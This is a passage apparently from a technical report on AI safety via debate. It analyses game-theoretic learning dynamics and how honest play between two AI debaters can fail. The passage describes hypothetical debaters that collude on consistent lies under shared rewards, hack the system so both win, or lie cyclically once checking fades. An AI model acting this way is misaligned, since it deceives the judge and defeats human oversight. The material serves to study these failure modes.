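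Learning converges to a saddle from some starting points, but these points form a set of measure zero by the avoidance theorem of Mazumdar and colleagues. Players who start at random, even within a tiny ball around the equilibrium, therefore converge to it with probability zero. The theorem assumes that the costs are twice continuously differentiable, that the size of J never exceeds some bound L, that every learning rate is below 1/L, and that updates never leave the strategy space, which must be open and convex.

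The proof treats one round of updates as a map from the space of strategies to itself. If the map sent two different points to the same point, the distance between them would equal the learning rate times the difference in their gradients. This is impossible when the learning rate is below 1/L, because that product is then smaller than the distance, so the map has a smooth inverse. By the stable manifold theorem, any path that stays close to a saddle forever must lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and such a surface has zero volume. A run that converges to the saddle must eventually enter this surface. Tracing the surface back through the inverse map, one round at a time, gives all the starting points that lead to it. These starting points also have zero volume, because a smooth inverse cannot turn zero volume into positive volume.

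In the debate game with s = 2, the surface is the line on which x is about 1.73 times y. A pair of debaters that starts exactly on this line returns to honest play, but if the pair starts off the line by a millionth, the error grows to about 1 after 19 units of time, or about 1,900 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

The assumptions fit neural networks poorly. Second derivatives of a network's cost usually grow without limit as the weights grow, so no single L bounds them for every setting of the weights. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) proves a local version that needs smooth gradients only near the equilibrium. Redundant weights produce zero eigenvalues, which the definition of a strict saddle excludes, but the proof still holds because it needs only one growing direction. Unequal learning rates,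 which both papers allow, are a bigger problem because they can turn a saddle into an attracting point when each player has several parameters. A developer should therefore look for saddles in J after multiplying each player's rows by that player's learning rate.

A version of the theorem also covers noisy gradients, which is closer to debate training. Each player's gradient estimate must be correct on average, and its noise must have bounded variance and some minimum strength in every direction. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, and the parameters must stay bounded. Then the probability that the players converge to a strict saddle is zero, wherever they start, because noise pushes them off the surface that leads there.

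Training runs end, and many reduce the learning rate to zero on a fixed schedule. If the remaining steps add up to 5 units of time, a displacement of 0.001 along the unstable line in the example grows only to about 0.04, so a run can end near a saddle and appear to have converged. If a developer later resumed training on the deployed system, the growth would restart.

The theorem does not predict where learning goes after it leaves the honest equilibrium. In a potential game, if play converges, it almost surely converges to a different Nash equilibrium, one that locally minimises the common function, and the players may be better off there. For example, *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that the worst Nash equilibrium of the potential game it studies is unstable under a broad class of gradient-like learning rules. In debate, however, an outcome that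 both debaters prefer to honest play is one that the developer most wants to avoid.

### Saddles in randomly drawn games

Mazumdar and colleagues used linear-quadratic games, a standard test bed from control theory, to see how common such equilibria are. Two players steer one system whose state is a pair of numbers. The next state is a matrix A times the current one, plus a push from each player. Each push is a fixed linear function of the state, so each player learns two coefficients. Each player minimizes a weighted sum, added up over time, of the squares of the two state numbers and of its own push. The weights on these three squares are 0.01, 1 and 0.01 for the first player, and 1, q and r for the second.

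For each setting of q and r between 0 and 1, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries uniform between 0 and 1. They found a global Nash equilibrium of each game with an iterative method that does not use gradient play, then computed the eigenvalues of J at that equilibrium. In every setting, at least 5 per cent of the games had a Nash equilibrium that was a strict saddle, and in some settings about a quarter did.

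In their 2019 follow-up, Mazumdar and colleagues repeated the search and reported a peak of around 250 games in 1,000, at r ≈ 0.35 and q = 0.01. They also varied how strongly the second player's push moves the first number, which the original experiment had fixed at zero. With q = 0.01, r = 0.1 and that strength anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, they found no saddles. This is hard to reconcile with the minimum of 5 per cent at zero strength, because a strict saddle persists under any small enough change to the game. Perhaps none of the strengths they tried was close enough to zero. Either way, the frequency depends heavily on how the games are drawn.

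In these games, under mild conditions, every fixed point of gradient play is a Nash equilibrium. If the only equilibrium is a saddle, gradient play has no stable point to converge to. Mazumdar and colleagues ran gradient play in two such games with a learning rate of 0.05, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium. In each game, the players moved away from the equilibrium and reached the same cycle around it from different starting points. Their time-averaged strategies did not approach the equilibrium either, although averaging does work for some learning rules in zero-sum games.

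One game had two negative real eigenvalues, −0.21 and −0.06. The other had a complex pair, −0.01 ± 0.08i, so play spiralled outwards. The determinant of J was positive in this second game, so the determinant test that works for two parameters would have missed the instability. The growth rate was about 0.01, so a small displacement takes roughly 1,400 steps to double.

Players with two coefficients each are much simpler than language models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often debate would go wrong. The comparison with the zero-sum case is more informative. When one player's cost is the negative of the other's, gradient play in linear-quadratic games always converges locally, so the saddles come from the rewards, not from how the players share a system.

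One remedy is to increase each player's own curvature. In *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) penalise each player by ρ times its squared deviation from a guide policy, which need not be an equilibrium. They prove for linear-quadratic games that a large enough ρ makes the real part of every eigenvalue positive, and in their numerical example ρ = 0.001 was enough. As ρ grows, however, the resting point moves towards the guide. They also cite earlier work in which random noise stabilises learning but makes the gradients noisier.

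When ρ is barely large enough to stabilise learning, the penalty can make play settle at a point less honest than the guide. In the debate game with s = 2, ρ has to exceed 0.73. Suppose the guide overstates Alice's case by 0.1 and is otherwise honest. With ρ = 1, learning settles where Alice overstates by 0.2 and Bob objects 0.1 too little. With ρ = 3, Alice overstates by 0.09.

### Where common interest could enter debate

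Irving and colleagues kept debate zero-sum in the variants they propose. When they consider replacing a win or a loss with a graded score, Alice gets a score between −1 and 1 and Bob gets its negative. They explain why it would be a mistake to reward both debaters whenever both are honest, even though training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. The developer has no prior definition of honesty on which to base the reward, so the debaters could collude on statements that sound consistent but are both lies. Neither debater has to plan this. If the shared reward is strong enough, the honest equilibrium is a saddle, and ordinary gradient steps can lead both debaters away from it together, even from a starting point arbitrarily close to honest play.

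Developers might also add bonuses for format, length or agreement, which carry different risks. A reward for the format or length of a debater's own text adds no coupling, but a penalty on the length of the whole transcript does. Suppose the penalty adds (k/2)(x + y)² to each debater's cost, where x and y now measure how far each debater's length departs from its equilibrium value. This adds k to both the coupling and each debater's own curvature, so the determinant becomes ad + k(a + d) + b², which is positive for every positive k. More generally, if a cost curves upward or stays flat in every joint direction, adding it to both sides of a zero-sum game cannot turn a differential Nash equilibrium into a saddle.

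The bonuses that can destabilise honest play are those that grow when both debaters move away from it together. The agreement bonus above does this because it multiplies Alice's boldness by Bob's leniency. An agreement bonus written as a squared penalty on disagreement would be as harmless as the length penalty, at least near the equilibrium. The bonus must also be large enough, and the threshold depends on the direction in which the debaters move. For changes that barely affect the judge's scores, such as a choice of jargon, a, b and d are all small. With all three at 0.01, a product bonus with s above about 0.014 makes honest play a saddle, so a shared bonus would probably first destabilise habits that the judge barely scores.

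Self-play weakens the protection that competition provides. Suppose both debaters earn a bonus t·xy for moving in the same direction. With separate weights and a = b = d = 1, honest play attracts as long as t is below 1.41. If a single weight w instead controls the same habit in both roles, the gradients from the two roles add up to (a + d − 2t)w. The opposed coupling cancels, so honest play repels once t exceeds 1. A network with many shared weights keeps some opposed coupling between different weights, so it loses only part of the protection.

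Adding debaters can also bring back common interest. Irving and colleagues describe a version in which a different Alice and Bob speak at each step and the judge scores each pair separately, so a later Alice has no reason to defend an earlier one's lie. They observe that giving every Alice the same score would reproduce the two-player game, but under gradient play it would do so only in part. Two Alices with the same reward play a common-interest game with each other, and a Nash equilibrium requires only that neither gains by changing alone. Honest play could therefore be an equilibrium even if the two would gain from a coordinated lie, in which one makes a false claim and the other defends it, as long as either change alone would lower their reward. In the two-player game, a single Alice controls both statements and would gain from that lie, so honest play would not be an equilibrium.

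The debaters might also create a common interest themselves. The 2018 paper raises the possibility that Alice hacks the system so that both debaters win forever. Bob's incentive to expose her comes from the zero-sum reward, so it disappears once he expects to win too.

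## Stable learning points that are not equilibria

A strong common interest between the debaters can drive learning away from an honest equilibrium. A strictly zero-sum debate avoids this problem, because every differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game attracts gradient play. But gradient play in such a game can also settle at a non-Nash attractor, a point where one debater would gain by changing its strategy alone but never learns to. The competitive coupling that stabilizes honest equilibria also stabilizes these points.

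### How an opponent's reply can hide a gain

Suppose Alice's answer contains a false claim with two weak spots, its arithmetic and its source. Let y measure where Bob aims his criticism. At y = 0 he objects vaguely to both, positive values concentrate on the arithmetic, and negative values concentrate on the source. Let x measure how Alice divides her defence, with 0 for an even split, negative values for guarding the arithmetic and positive values for guarding the source. In this invented game Alice's cost is

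f = x² + 2xy + ½y²

and Bob's is −f. The first term penalises Alice for a lopsided defence, and the last is what she loses when Bob's criticism is specific, whichever spot he picks. The middle term raises her cost when Bob attacks the spot she has left open and lowers it when he attacks the one she guards.

Both players' slopes are zero at x = 0, y = 0. If Alice stays there, Bob gains ½y² by moving to any nonzero y, so the point is not even a local Nash equilibrium. It still attracts gradient learning, because the game Jacobian J = [[2, 2], [−2, −1]] has eigenvalues 0.5 ± 1.32i, whose real parts are positive.

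To see why, suppose a disturbance moves Bob to y = 0.1, slightly towards the arithmetic. He earns more by going further, and he reaches about 0.118 after 0.37 units of time. As he moves, Alice shifts her defence towards the arithmetic. His slope is zero when her shift is half the size of his, and beyond that he earns more by easing off. He is back at 0 after 1.83 units, then overshoots to about −0.036 on the source side, and Alice follows him there. After a full turn of 4.75 units, his departure is about 0.009, less than a tenth of what it was.

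Training therefore ends with Bob objecting vaguely and the false claim standing. A specific objection would beat Alice as she is at the end of training, and the judge would reward it. But Bob learns in small steps, and Alice covers each weak spot before he has learned to attack it properly. (Bob would also choose this point as a Stackelberg leader, since Alice's best reply to any y leaves him ½y² worse off, a reading that matters when debaters learn at unequal speeds.)

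### When coupling holds a point in place

Mazumdar and colleagues show that families of zero-sum games have stable learning points that are not Nash equilibria. In one such family, Alice's cost is (a/2)x² + bxy + (c/2)y², and Bob's cost is the negative of Alice's. If a > c > 0 and b² > ac, the origin attracts gradient learning but is not a Nash equilibrium.

The condition a > c means that Alice's curvature, which pulls play inward, outweighs Bob's, which pushes it outward. If the learning rates differ, each curvature is first multiplied by that debater's rate. The condition b² > ac means that the coupling is strong enough for Alice's reply to reverse Bob's slope. Her best reply to y is x = −(b/a)y, which changes Bob's slope from bx + cy to (c − b²/a)y. When b² > ac, this has the opposite sign to y, so Bob gains by moving back toward the origin. In the example, the slope is −y. If b² < ac,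 the origin is a saddle, Alice's reply is too weak to stop Bob, and he learns the objection.

These inequalities are strict, so a small enough change to the costs shifts the point slightly but leaves it a non-Nash attractor. Such a point is therefore as robust as an honest equilibrium that passes the second-derivative test, and a developer cannot expect the noise and irregularity of real training to remove it.

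With more parameters, both debaters can miss gains at once. If they play two copies of the game above at the same time, with the roles swapped in one copy, the origin still attracts, but Alice and Bob each have a direction in which they would gain by moving alone. Attraction requires the sum of both players' own curvatures over all parameters to be positive, but a large network can satisfy that while missing gains in many directions.

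A non-Nash attractor can also be honest. In the earlier example where the judge's bias lowers Alice's own curvature to −0.05, honest play is no longer a Nash equilibrium. The eigenvalues of J become about 0.025 ± i, so small departures from honest play still die out, but at a quarter of the former rate. Bob's readiness to object keeps Alice honest, although without it the judge would reward her for overstating. But a guarantee about equilibria no longer covers this point, and if Bob stopped learning, any small overstatement by Alice would grow.

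### Why a settled loss curve is not enough

In the game with the false claim, training shows every ordinary sign of convergence: Alice's cost settles at 0, both slopes go to 0, and the weights stop moving. The safety case discussion showed that a flat reward curve can hide a cycle, but here a developer who also checked that the weights had stopped moving would still be wrong to infer an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues count diminishing returns from further training as evidence of a local equilibrium. That evidence would also be misleading in this game, because further joint training yields nothing, however long it lasts.

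Their other proposal, holding one debater fixed while training the other, works well here. With Alice fixed at x = 0, any small departure by Bob doubles about every 0.69 units of time, and his reward rises. The developer has to run the check on both debaters, because holding Bob fixed and training Alice would reveal nothing.

The check must also run long enough. If Bob's missed gain had a curvature of 0.01 instead of 1, his departure would take about 69 units to double, and a short run could miss it. The check also works only if Bob's training can discover the objection, because a debater that never tries a line of argument gets no signal that the judge would reward it, whether or not Alice is fixed.

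### What optimistic learning adds

*The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) bears on whether a better learning rule would avoid these points. It compares gradient play in zero-sum games with an optimistic variant, in which each player moves in proportion to twice its current slope minus its previous one. The variant had attracted interest because it converges in games with payoffs like xy, where gradient play spirals outward.

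"The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization" proves that, for small steps, the points that are stable under gradient play include every local Nash equilibrium at which no eigenvalue of J has a real part of zero. The points that are stable under the optimistic method include all the points that are stable under gradient play. Both inclusions can be strict, so switching to the optimistic method never removes a non-Nash attractor and can create new ones. For instance, suppose Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y, and Alice's cost, which is Bob's gain, is ½x² + ½y² + 4xy. The eigenvalues of J at the origin are about ±3.87i, and gradient play with finite steps spirals away. The optimistic method damps the rotation and converges to the origin, although the origin is not a Nash equilibrium, because Bob would gain ½y² by moving from 0 to y.

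The paper's example of a point that is stable under both methods has cost −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy. Here Alice is the one who could gain by leaving the origin if Bob stayed there. The eigenvalues of J are real, 0.2 and 0.55, so the debaters return to the origin without circling it. Oscillation is therefore not a reliable sign that a stable point is not an equilibrium. The cost curves strongly in Bob's variable, so he adjusts quickly to about 0.6 times Alice's departure, which turns her incentive to leave into a smaller incentive to return.

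Daskalakis and Panageas also built a two-parameter function with several kinds of resting point, and ran gradient play and the optimistic method on it from 10,000 random starting points each. Gradient play reached a local Nash equilibrium in 78 per cent of runs and a stable point that was not a local Nash equilibrium in 19 per cent. The optimistic method reached them in 35.4 and 54.8 per cent of runs, respectively. The remaining runs did not converge. Only these totals are usable, because the paper's labels for the individual points do not fit its own construction. The totals do not estimate how often the problem arises, because the function was designed to contain stable points that are not equilibria.

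A second experiment used a random polynomial in ten parameters with a local Nash equilibrium placed at the origin. The optimistic method reached this equilibrium from 87 per cent of starting points, compared with 79.3 per cent for gradient play. The optimistic method can enlarge the region from which learning reaches a good equilibrium, but it can do the same for a bad point.

### Why potential games are free of the problem

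Mazumdar and colleagues use the symmetry of J to show that every attracting point in a potential game is a Nash equilibrium. If J is symmetric and all its eigenvalues are positive, then vᵀJv is positive for every nonzero v. Choosing a v that changes only Bob's parameters shows that Bob's own curvature is positive in every direction, and the same holds for Alice.

The argument fails for zero-sum games because the coupling makes J asymmetric. In the game with the false claim, displacing Bob by 0.1 and Alice by −0.05 makes vᵀJv negative, so play at first moves away from the stable point, but the eigenvalues guarantee that it comes back.

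Learning can therefore leave a Nash equilibrium in a potential game, while in a zero-sum game it can settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Debate could avoid the second problem, as potential games do, only by giving the debaters a common objective, and Bob would then have no reason to expose Alice.

### Cutting the coupling out

*On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria) in Zero-Sum Games* (Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry, 2019) proposes local symplectic surgery, a learning rule whose only attracting points, leaving aside degenerate points, are differential Nash equilibria.

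The rule uses the fact that in a zero-sum game J = S + A, where S contains each player's own curvature and A contains the couplings between the players, which are equal and opposite. A resting point is a differential Nash equilibrium if S is positive definite, whereas it attracts gradient play if the eigenvalues of S + A have positive real parts. At a non-Nash attractor, S is not positive definite, but adding A gives the eigenvalues positive real parts. The rule removes A to prevent such attractors.

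To do this without knowing where the resting point is, let ω be the list of both players' slopes and d their unknown displacement from a nearby resting point. Then ω ≈ Jd, and solving Jv = ω gives v ≈ d. Multiplying v by Jᵀ, the transpose of J, gives approximately the slopes the players would see if the coupling had the opposite sign. The average of these slopes and the real ones is approximately ½(J + Jᵀ)d = Sd. If the players follow this average, each reacts only to its own displacement.

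In the game with the false claim, S has diagonal entries 2 and −1. Under the new rule, Alice's displacement shrinks at rate 2 and Bob's grows at rate 1, so Bob keeps moving away and learns the specific objection. S is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and the debaters no longer circle near a differential Nash equilibrium.

Solving Jv = ω exactly would take far too much computation for a large network. Local symplectic surgery instead keeps v as an additional vector, with one entry for every parameter of both players, and improves it by gradient descent on the squared error of Jv = ω plus a small penalty on the size of v. The penalty keeps the problem well behaved where J is singular, and it vanishes at resting points. v has to adapt faster than the players' parameters, so that it is nearly correct whenever their updates use it.

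The rule uses only products of J or its transpose with a vector, so it never has to compute J itself. Automatic differentiation provides each product with about as much computation as a gradient. By the paper's formulas, each update takes four such products besides the ordinary gradients. Mazumdar and colleagues say the rule needs computation on the same order as other methods that use second derivatives, and acknowledge that it is inherently slower than using gradients alone.

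#### The toy experiment and the rival methods

They tested the rule on the function e^(−0.01(x² + y²))·((0.3x² + y)² + (0.5y² + x)²), which has three local Nash equilibria and one non-Nash attractor. Gradient play converged to any of the four, depending on where it started. The idealised version of the new rule, with the equation for v solved exactly, converged only to the equilibria, even from a starting point that led gradient play to the non-Nash attractor. The practical version took longer. It followed gradient play at first and began to circle the non-Nash attractor, leaving only after v had approached its exact solution.

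In this toy game the published comparison covers only ordinary gradient play. The evidence against rival methods is a set of proofs for another game, in which Alice's cost is ½x² + xy + 0.05y². Bob would gain 0.05y² by moving alone, yet the origin attracts gradient play, with eigenvalues 0.45 ± 0.835i. Three alternatives also settle there:

- Consensus optimisation adds a pull towards points where all slopes are small, which strengthens the attraction of every resting point, whether or not it is an equilibrium.
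- The symplectic gradient adjustment damps rotation by adding a correction built from A. It was designed to speed up convergence, and at this point it does so.
- Gradient play in which Alice learns much faster than Bob makes her follow him at x = −y, after which his departure shrinks at rate 0.9.

The first two have a strength setting, and no positive value of it prevents the failure.

Mazumdar and co-authors also trained a small generative adversarial network to imitate a mixture of eight clusters of points. In some runs gradient play covered only part of the mixture while the new rule found all eight clusters, and in another both succeeded. These runs used an adaptive optimiser and constant step sizes, which the theory does not cover, so they are some evidence that the rule can work outside its assumptions. They are not evidence that the failed runs had reached non-Nash attractors, because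 the comparison covered the quality of the imitations but not the curvature at the end of training.

#### Obstacles for debate

The guarantee assumes that no eigenvalue of J has a real part of zero at any resting point. Large networks have redundant weights, which produce zero eigenvalues at every resting point, so the theorem does not apply to them as stated. The products with J would also be hard to estimate in debate. Gradients there come from sampled text and a judge's noisy votes, and second derivatives would probably be noisier still.

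Even a perfect implementation of local symplectic surgery would select for equilibria, which need not be honest. In the first invented game, the fully developed deceptive technique at x = 3 is a differential Nash equilibrium, and the surgery would settle there as readily as at honest play. It could also make honest play unstable where gradient play does not. With the biased judge described above, honest play is a non-Nash attractor, so gradient play returns to it. The surgery removes the coupling that stops Alice's overstatement from growing, which would then grow at a rate of 0.05. Developers would prefer the surgery if they trusted the judge, but might be better off without it if they suspected a small bias.

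### Cycles with no resting point

The surgery only controls what happens near resting points, and its inventors acknowledge that it might converge to a cycle elsewhere. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, construct simple games where gradient play and many related algorithms converge to cycles.

One example is a slight modification of the xy game. Alice's cost is xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴) for small ε, and Bob's is the negative of that. The extra term slightly lowers Bob's cost as y moves away from 0 in either direction, but this benefit shrinks once y is more than 1 from 0. The only resting point is the origin. The distance r from the origin grows when the players are near it, and the quartic term makes r shrink when they are far away. Averaged over a full turn, r changes at a rate of about ε(r/2 − 3r³/8), which is zero at r ≈ 1.15. Whether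 the players start inside or outside the circle of that radius, they end up on a loop close to it, and no point on the loop is a resting point.

If debaters were on such a loop, Alice's cost would swing between about −0.67 and 0.67, while its average over one loop would stay near zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, one loop takes about 630 steps, so a log that averages over several thousand steps would look flat. The final system's honesty would depend on where in the loop the developer stopped training.

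In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, then moves from its original position using the slope it found there. This method spirals inward in the plain xy game but ends on the loop in the modified game. Hsieh and colleagues explain this with a general theorem. With suitably shrinking steps, gradient play, the extragradient and optimistic methods, and several others all eventually follow the same continuous motion. If that motion has an attractor, whether a point or a loop, any of these methods that starts close enough will converge to it with probability as near to 1 as desired, provided the steps are small enough. The theorem also covers noisy gradients, so noise does not prevent debaters from converging to a non-Nash attractor.

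The plain xy game is a misleading guide because its continuous motion neither approaches the origin nor leaves it, so a correction proportional to the step size determines whether the players converge. In the modified game, the outward push has a fixed size. By a rough calculation, the extragradient correction outweighs this push near the origin only if the step size exceeds ε. Even then, the players would settle at the origin, where Bob could gain by moving. In the paper's simulations, the optimiser Adam and consensus optimisation also escaped the loop but settled at the origin.

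Their other game has an attracting resting point with two loops around it. The inner loop repels and the outer one attracts, so play that starts inside the inner loop converges to the point, while play that starts outside it ends up on the outer loop. Noise makes the point harder to reach because it can carry the players across the inner loop before they settle. Hsieh and colleagues call the point the desirable solution, but it fails the second-derivative test. It lies at about 0.08 for Alice and 0.41 for Bob, and Bob's own curvature there is about −0.37, so he could gain by moving alone. The only known attractors in this game are therefore the outer loop and a point that is not a Nash equilibrium.

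Averaging the parameters over time, a common remedy for cycling, does not solve the problem. In this second game, the average settled at a point where the gradient was not zero, so the debaters had not learned to play it and would leave it at once if training resumed there. Hsieh and colleagues say it is unknown whether such loops occur in large-scale training, and they do not claim that the loops are the main reason adversarial training fails.

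### Limits on any general fix

The modified xy game also shows why no learning rule can both always converge and stop only at local Nash equilibria. Every local Nash equilibrium is a resting point, and the game's only resting point is the origin. The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium because Bob gains by leaving it. The game therefore has no local Nash equilibrium, so a rule that stops only at such equilibria cannot converge in this game.

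According to Hsieh and colleagues, Letcher's *On the impossibility of global convergence in multi-loss optimization* (2020) goes further, showing that in some zero-sum games every "reasonable" deterministic algorithm may fail to converge. "Reasonable" excludes methods that settle at bad unstable points, as Adam does in the modified xy game. Hsieh and colleagues describe their own result, that noisy versions of these methods avoid unstable points and loops with probability 1, as a counterpart of that requirement for random algorithms. They also cite a proof by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis that no deterministic method can reach a resting point, equilibrium or not, in polynomial time in every zero-sum game with constraints on the players' choices.

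These results describe worst-case games, and a developer of debate can partly choose the game. If the rules and the judge make honest play a differential Nash equilibrium, the game has at least one good attracting point, so the objection that there may be nothing to converge to no longer applies. Non-Nash attractors and loops may still exist elsewhere. Debaters who are close enough to honest play will still return to it, but a run can end up at one of these attractors or loops if it starts further away or if a large disturbance pushes it out of the region from which learning returns.

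## How checking can fade once both debaters are honest

Exposing lies earns a debater a reward only while its opponent is lying. Irving and colleagues write that once both debaters are honest, they could forget how to point out flaws, or at least lies, and one of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

The second-derivative test does not show whether checking will fade, because it assumes that each player can change its strategy slightly in every direction. A debater that never lies is at a boundary, since it cannot lie any less. We can analyze this boundary directly in a small game with invented payoffs.

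### The lying-and-checking game

Alice lies with probability x, and Bob checks her argument with probability q. Alice gains 1 point if she lies and Bob doesn't check, loses 1 if she lies and he checks, and gets 0 if she is honest. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's, minus k whenever he checks.

| | Bob checks | Bob does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lies | Alice −1, Bob 1 − k | Alice 1, Bob −1 |
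| Alice is honest | Alice 0, Bob −k | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

On average, Alice earns 1 − 2q more by lying than by being honest, and Bob earns 2x − k more by checking than by not checking. Bob loses k whenever he checks, so the payoffs do not quite sum to zero. This does not affect learning, because giving Alice k whenever Bob checks would make the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives.

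The sign of k depends on the rules and the judge. It is positive when a word limit makes a debater give up part of its own case to examine the other side's, or when the judge marks down objections that find nothing. It is negative when the judge values careful checking even of an honest argument. Irving and colleagues note that behaviour near the equilibrium depends critically on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values a better argument compared with having flaws pointed out.

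Replicator dynamics is a learning rule under which the probability of a move grows in proportion to how much better than average it does. Here it gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2q) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2x − k).

The same rule is simpler in log odds. The log odds of lying, ln(x/(1 − x)), change at the rate 1 − 2q, and the log odds of checking change at the rate 2x − k. One unit of time is 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01.

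### When checking pays even against an honest opponent

Suppose k = −0.1. Full honesty with full checking is then a strict equilibrium, since Alice would lose 1 by lying and Bob would lose 0.1 by not checking. Near this equilibrium, lying decays at a rate of 1 and non-checking at a rate of 0.1, so non-checking halves about every 7 units of time. Bob's gain from checking, 2x + 0.1, is positive whatever Alice does. Play therefore converges to the honest equilibrium, even if Alice profits from lying at first, unless Bob starts out never checking or Alice starts out always lying.

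This point attracts because it is strict. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, study a family of learning rules called follow the regularised leader. Each player keeps a running total of what each of its moves would have earned, and plays the mixture that maximises this total minus a penalty, which keeps the player from committing to one move too early. With an entropy penalty and very small steps, the rule becomes replicator dynamics. Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria attract under such rules, and Flokas and colleagues prove that no other equilibrium does.

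Their proof covers smooth motion with exact payoffs. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, prove the same equivalence for step-by-step learning with noisy payoffs, including the case where a player sees only the payoff of the move it made. This is closer to debate training, where a debater learns the verdict only on the argument it gave. For any probability below 1, play that starts close enough to the equilibrium converges with at least that probability, provided the learning rates shrink suitably. Convergence isn't certain because one unlucky estimate can throw the players far from the equilibrium.

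The theorem treats all strict equilibria alike, however small the loss from deviating, but the size of that loss matters a great deal when a network trains at a constant learning rate.

### When checking costs nothing

Now let k = 0. Against an honest Alice, Bob earns the same whether he checks or not. Alice stays honest as long as he checks at least half the time, so x = 0 with any q from 0.5 to 1 is an equilibrium. At q = 0.9, a small amount of lying decays at a rate of 0.8, but q does not return to 0.9 if it changes. In earlier examples, flat directions in a network's weights were harmless when every point along them was equally honest. Every point near q = 0.9 is also honest, but the line of honest equilibria ends at q = 0.5, and below that Alice earns more by lying.

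Noise can move Bob along the line. Suppose he wins half his debates against an honest Alice, so his average reward is 0.5 whether or not he checks, and he sees only the result of the move he made. A standard way to estimate what each move would have earned, which Giannou and colleagues include in their analysis, is to divide the reward by the probability of the move he made and count the other move as zero. When he checks with probability q = 0.9, a debate in which he checks adds about 0.56 on average to the score for checking, and a debate in which he does not check adds 5 on average to the score for not checking. These effects balance over many debates, but individual updates push q up or down at random.

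This example assumes that Alice almost never lies, that the learning rate is a constant 0.01, and that each comparison of the two moves has an error with a standard deviation of 1, which is the right order of magnitude for this estimator. If Bob starts out checking 90 per cent of the time, his log odds of checking have to fall by about 2.2 to reach 50 per cent. With k = 0, they follow a random walk with no drift, which is certain to fall that far eventually and does so within about 106,000 updates in half of all runs. With k = −0.1, the chance that they ever fall that far is less than one in 10¹⁸. With k = −0.01, it is about one in 81, although the equilibrium is still strict. With a cost of k = 0.1, Bob's checking falls to 50 per cent in about 2,200 updates even without noise.

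Replicator dynamics multiplies the probability of each move, so it cannot bring back lying once the probability of lying is zero. In the model, a long honest spell makes lying so rare that it would take a similarly long time to return. Trained networks probably keep a higher probability of lying, because the weights that produce lies are also used for other things and because training usually includes some random exploration. If exploration keeps Alice lying once in 1,000 debates, checking earns Bob 0.002 more than not checking, which has the same effect as k = −0.002. On the assumptions above, the probability of checking then has about a 42 per cent chance of ever drifting to one half, instead of being certain to do so.

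The dynamics keep q(1 − q)xᵏ(1 − x)²⁻ᵏ constant, which determines how much lying follows once Bob has drifted too far. Suppose k = 0 and Alice lies in 1 of every 1,000 debates (x = 0.001). If Bob's checking has slipped to 40 per cent (q = 0.4), lying grows to a peak of about 2 per cent, which leads him to check more, and it then dies out with checking at 60 per cent. If his checking has slipped to 10 per cent, lying peaks at about 40 per cent before checking recovers to 90 per cent. The longer Bob's checking fades before Alice exploits it, the higher lying peaks.

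Flokas and colleagues assume that players at an equilibrium use every move that would do equally well there, which is true in all but exceptional games. At k = 0 the assumption fails at both ends of the line. With full checking, Bob has an equally good move that he never uses, and with checking at one half, Alice has one. Their conclusion still holds at those points, because play that starts at a neighbouring point on the line stays there.

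### When checking has a cost

With k = 0.1, honest play is no longer an equilibrium. If Alice never lies, Bob's payoff is 0.1 higher when he doesn't check, and if Bob never checks, Alice gains by lying. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, Alice lies in 5 per cent of debates, leaving Bob indifferent between checking and not checking, and Bob checks half the time, leaving Alice indifferent between lying and being honest. The linearised dynamics there have purely imaginary eigenvalues, ±0.218i, so small departures neither grow nor shrink, and play circles the equilibrium about once every 29 units of time.

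Larger circles look much more like the 2018 cycle. Suppose Alice starts by lying 5 per cent of the time and Bob starts by checking 90 per cent of the time. Alice's lying falls to less than one in a million, and Bob's checking slowly declines because he finds nothing. Lying stays below 5 per cent for about 46 units, and by the end of that period Bob checks only 10 per cent of the time. Lying then rises to 51 per cent before his checking catches up, and it drops back below 5 per cent about 10 units after it first passed that level. A developer who tested the system at a random moment would most likely find almost no lying.

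The cycle does not show up in long-run averages. Bob's log odds return to their starting value after each full cycle, so 2x − 0.1 must average zero, and Alice's lying rate averages exactly 5 per cent however large the cycle is. By the same argument, Bob's checking rate averages exactly one half. Guarantees about time-averaged play, like those in the debate papers that Lechner and colleagues reviewed, therefore hold here even though the debaters keep cycling.

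Flokas and colleagues explain why no learning rule in the family can draw play toward the mixed equilibrium. In this game, the rate at which Alice's log odds change depends only on Bob's strategy, and the rate at which Bob's change depends only on Alice's. A patch of starting points in the plane of log odds can therefore change shape, but its area stays the same. If the mixed equilibrium attracted nearby play, some patch around it would shrink to a point. The argument doesn't apply to a strict equilibrium, because the log odds go to infinity there. The patch keeps its area while the probabilities it represents converge to a corner.

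The circles do not attract play either, unlike the loops in the modified xy game. A disturbance moves the debaters to a wider or narrower circle, where they stay until the next disturbance. Flokas and colleagues prove that, for replicator dynamics and similar rules, every set that attracts all nearby play contains at least one combination of unmixed strategies. A narrow band around the 5 per cent equilibrium contains no such combination, so it cannot attract all nearby play under these rules.

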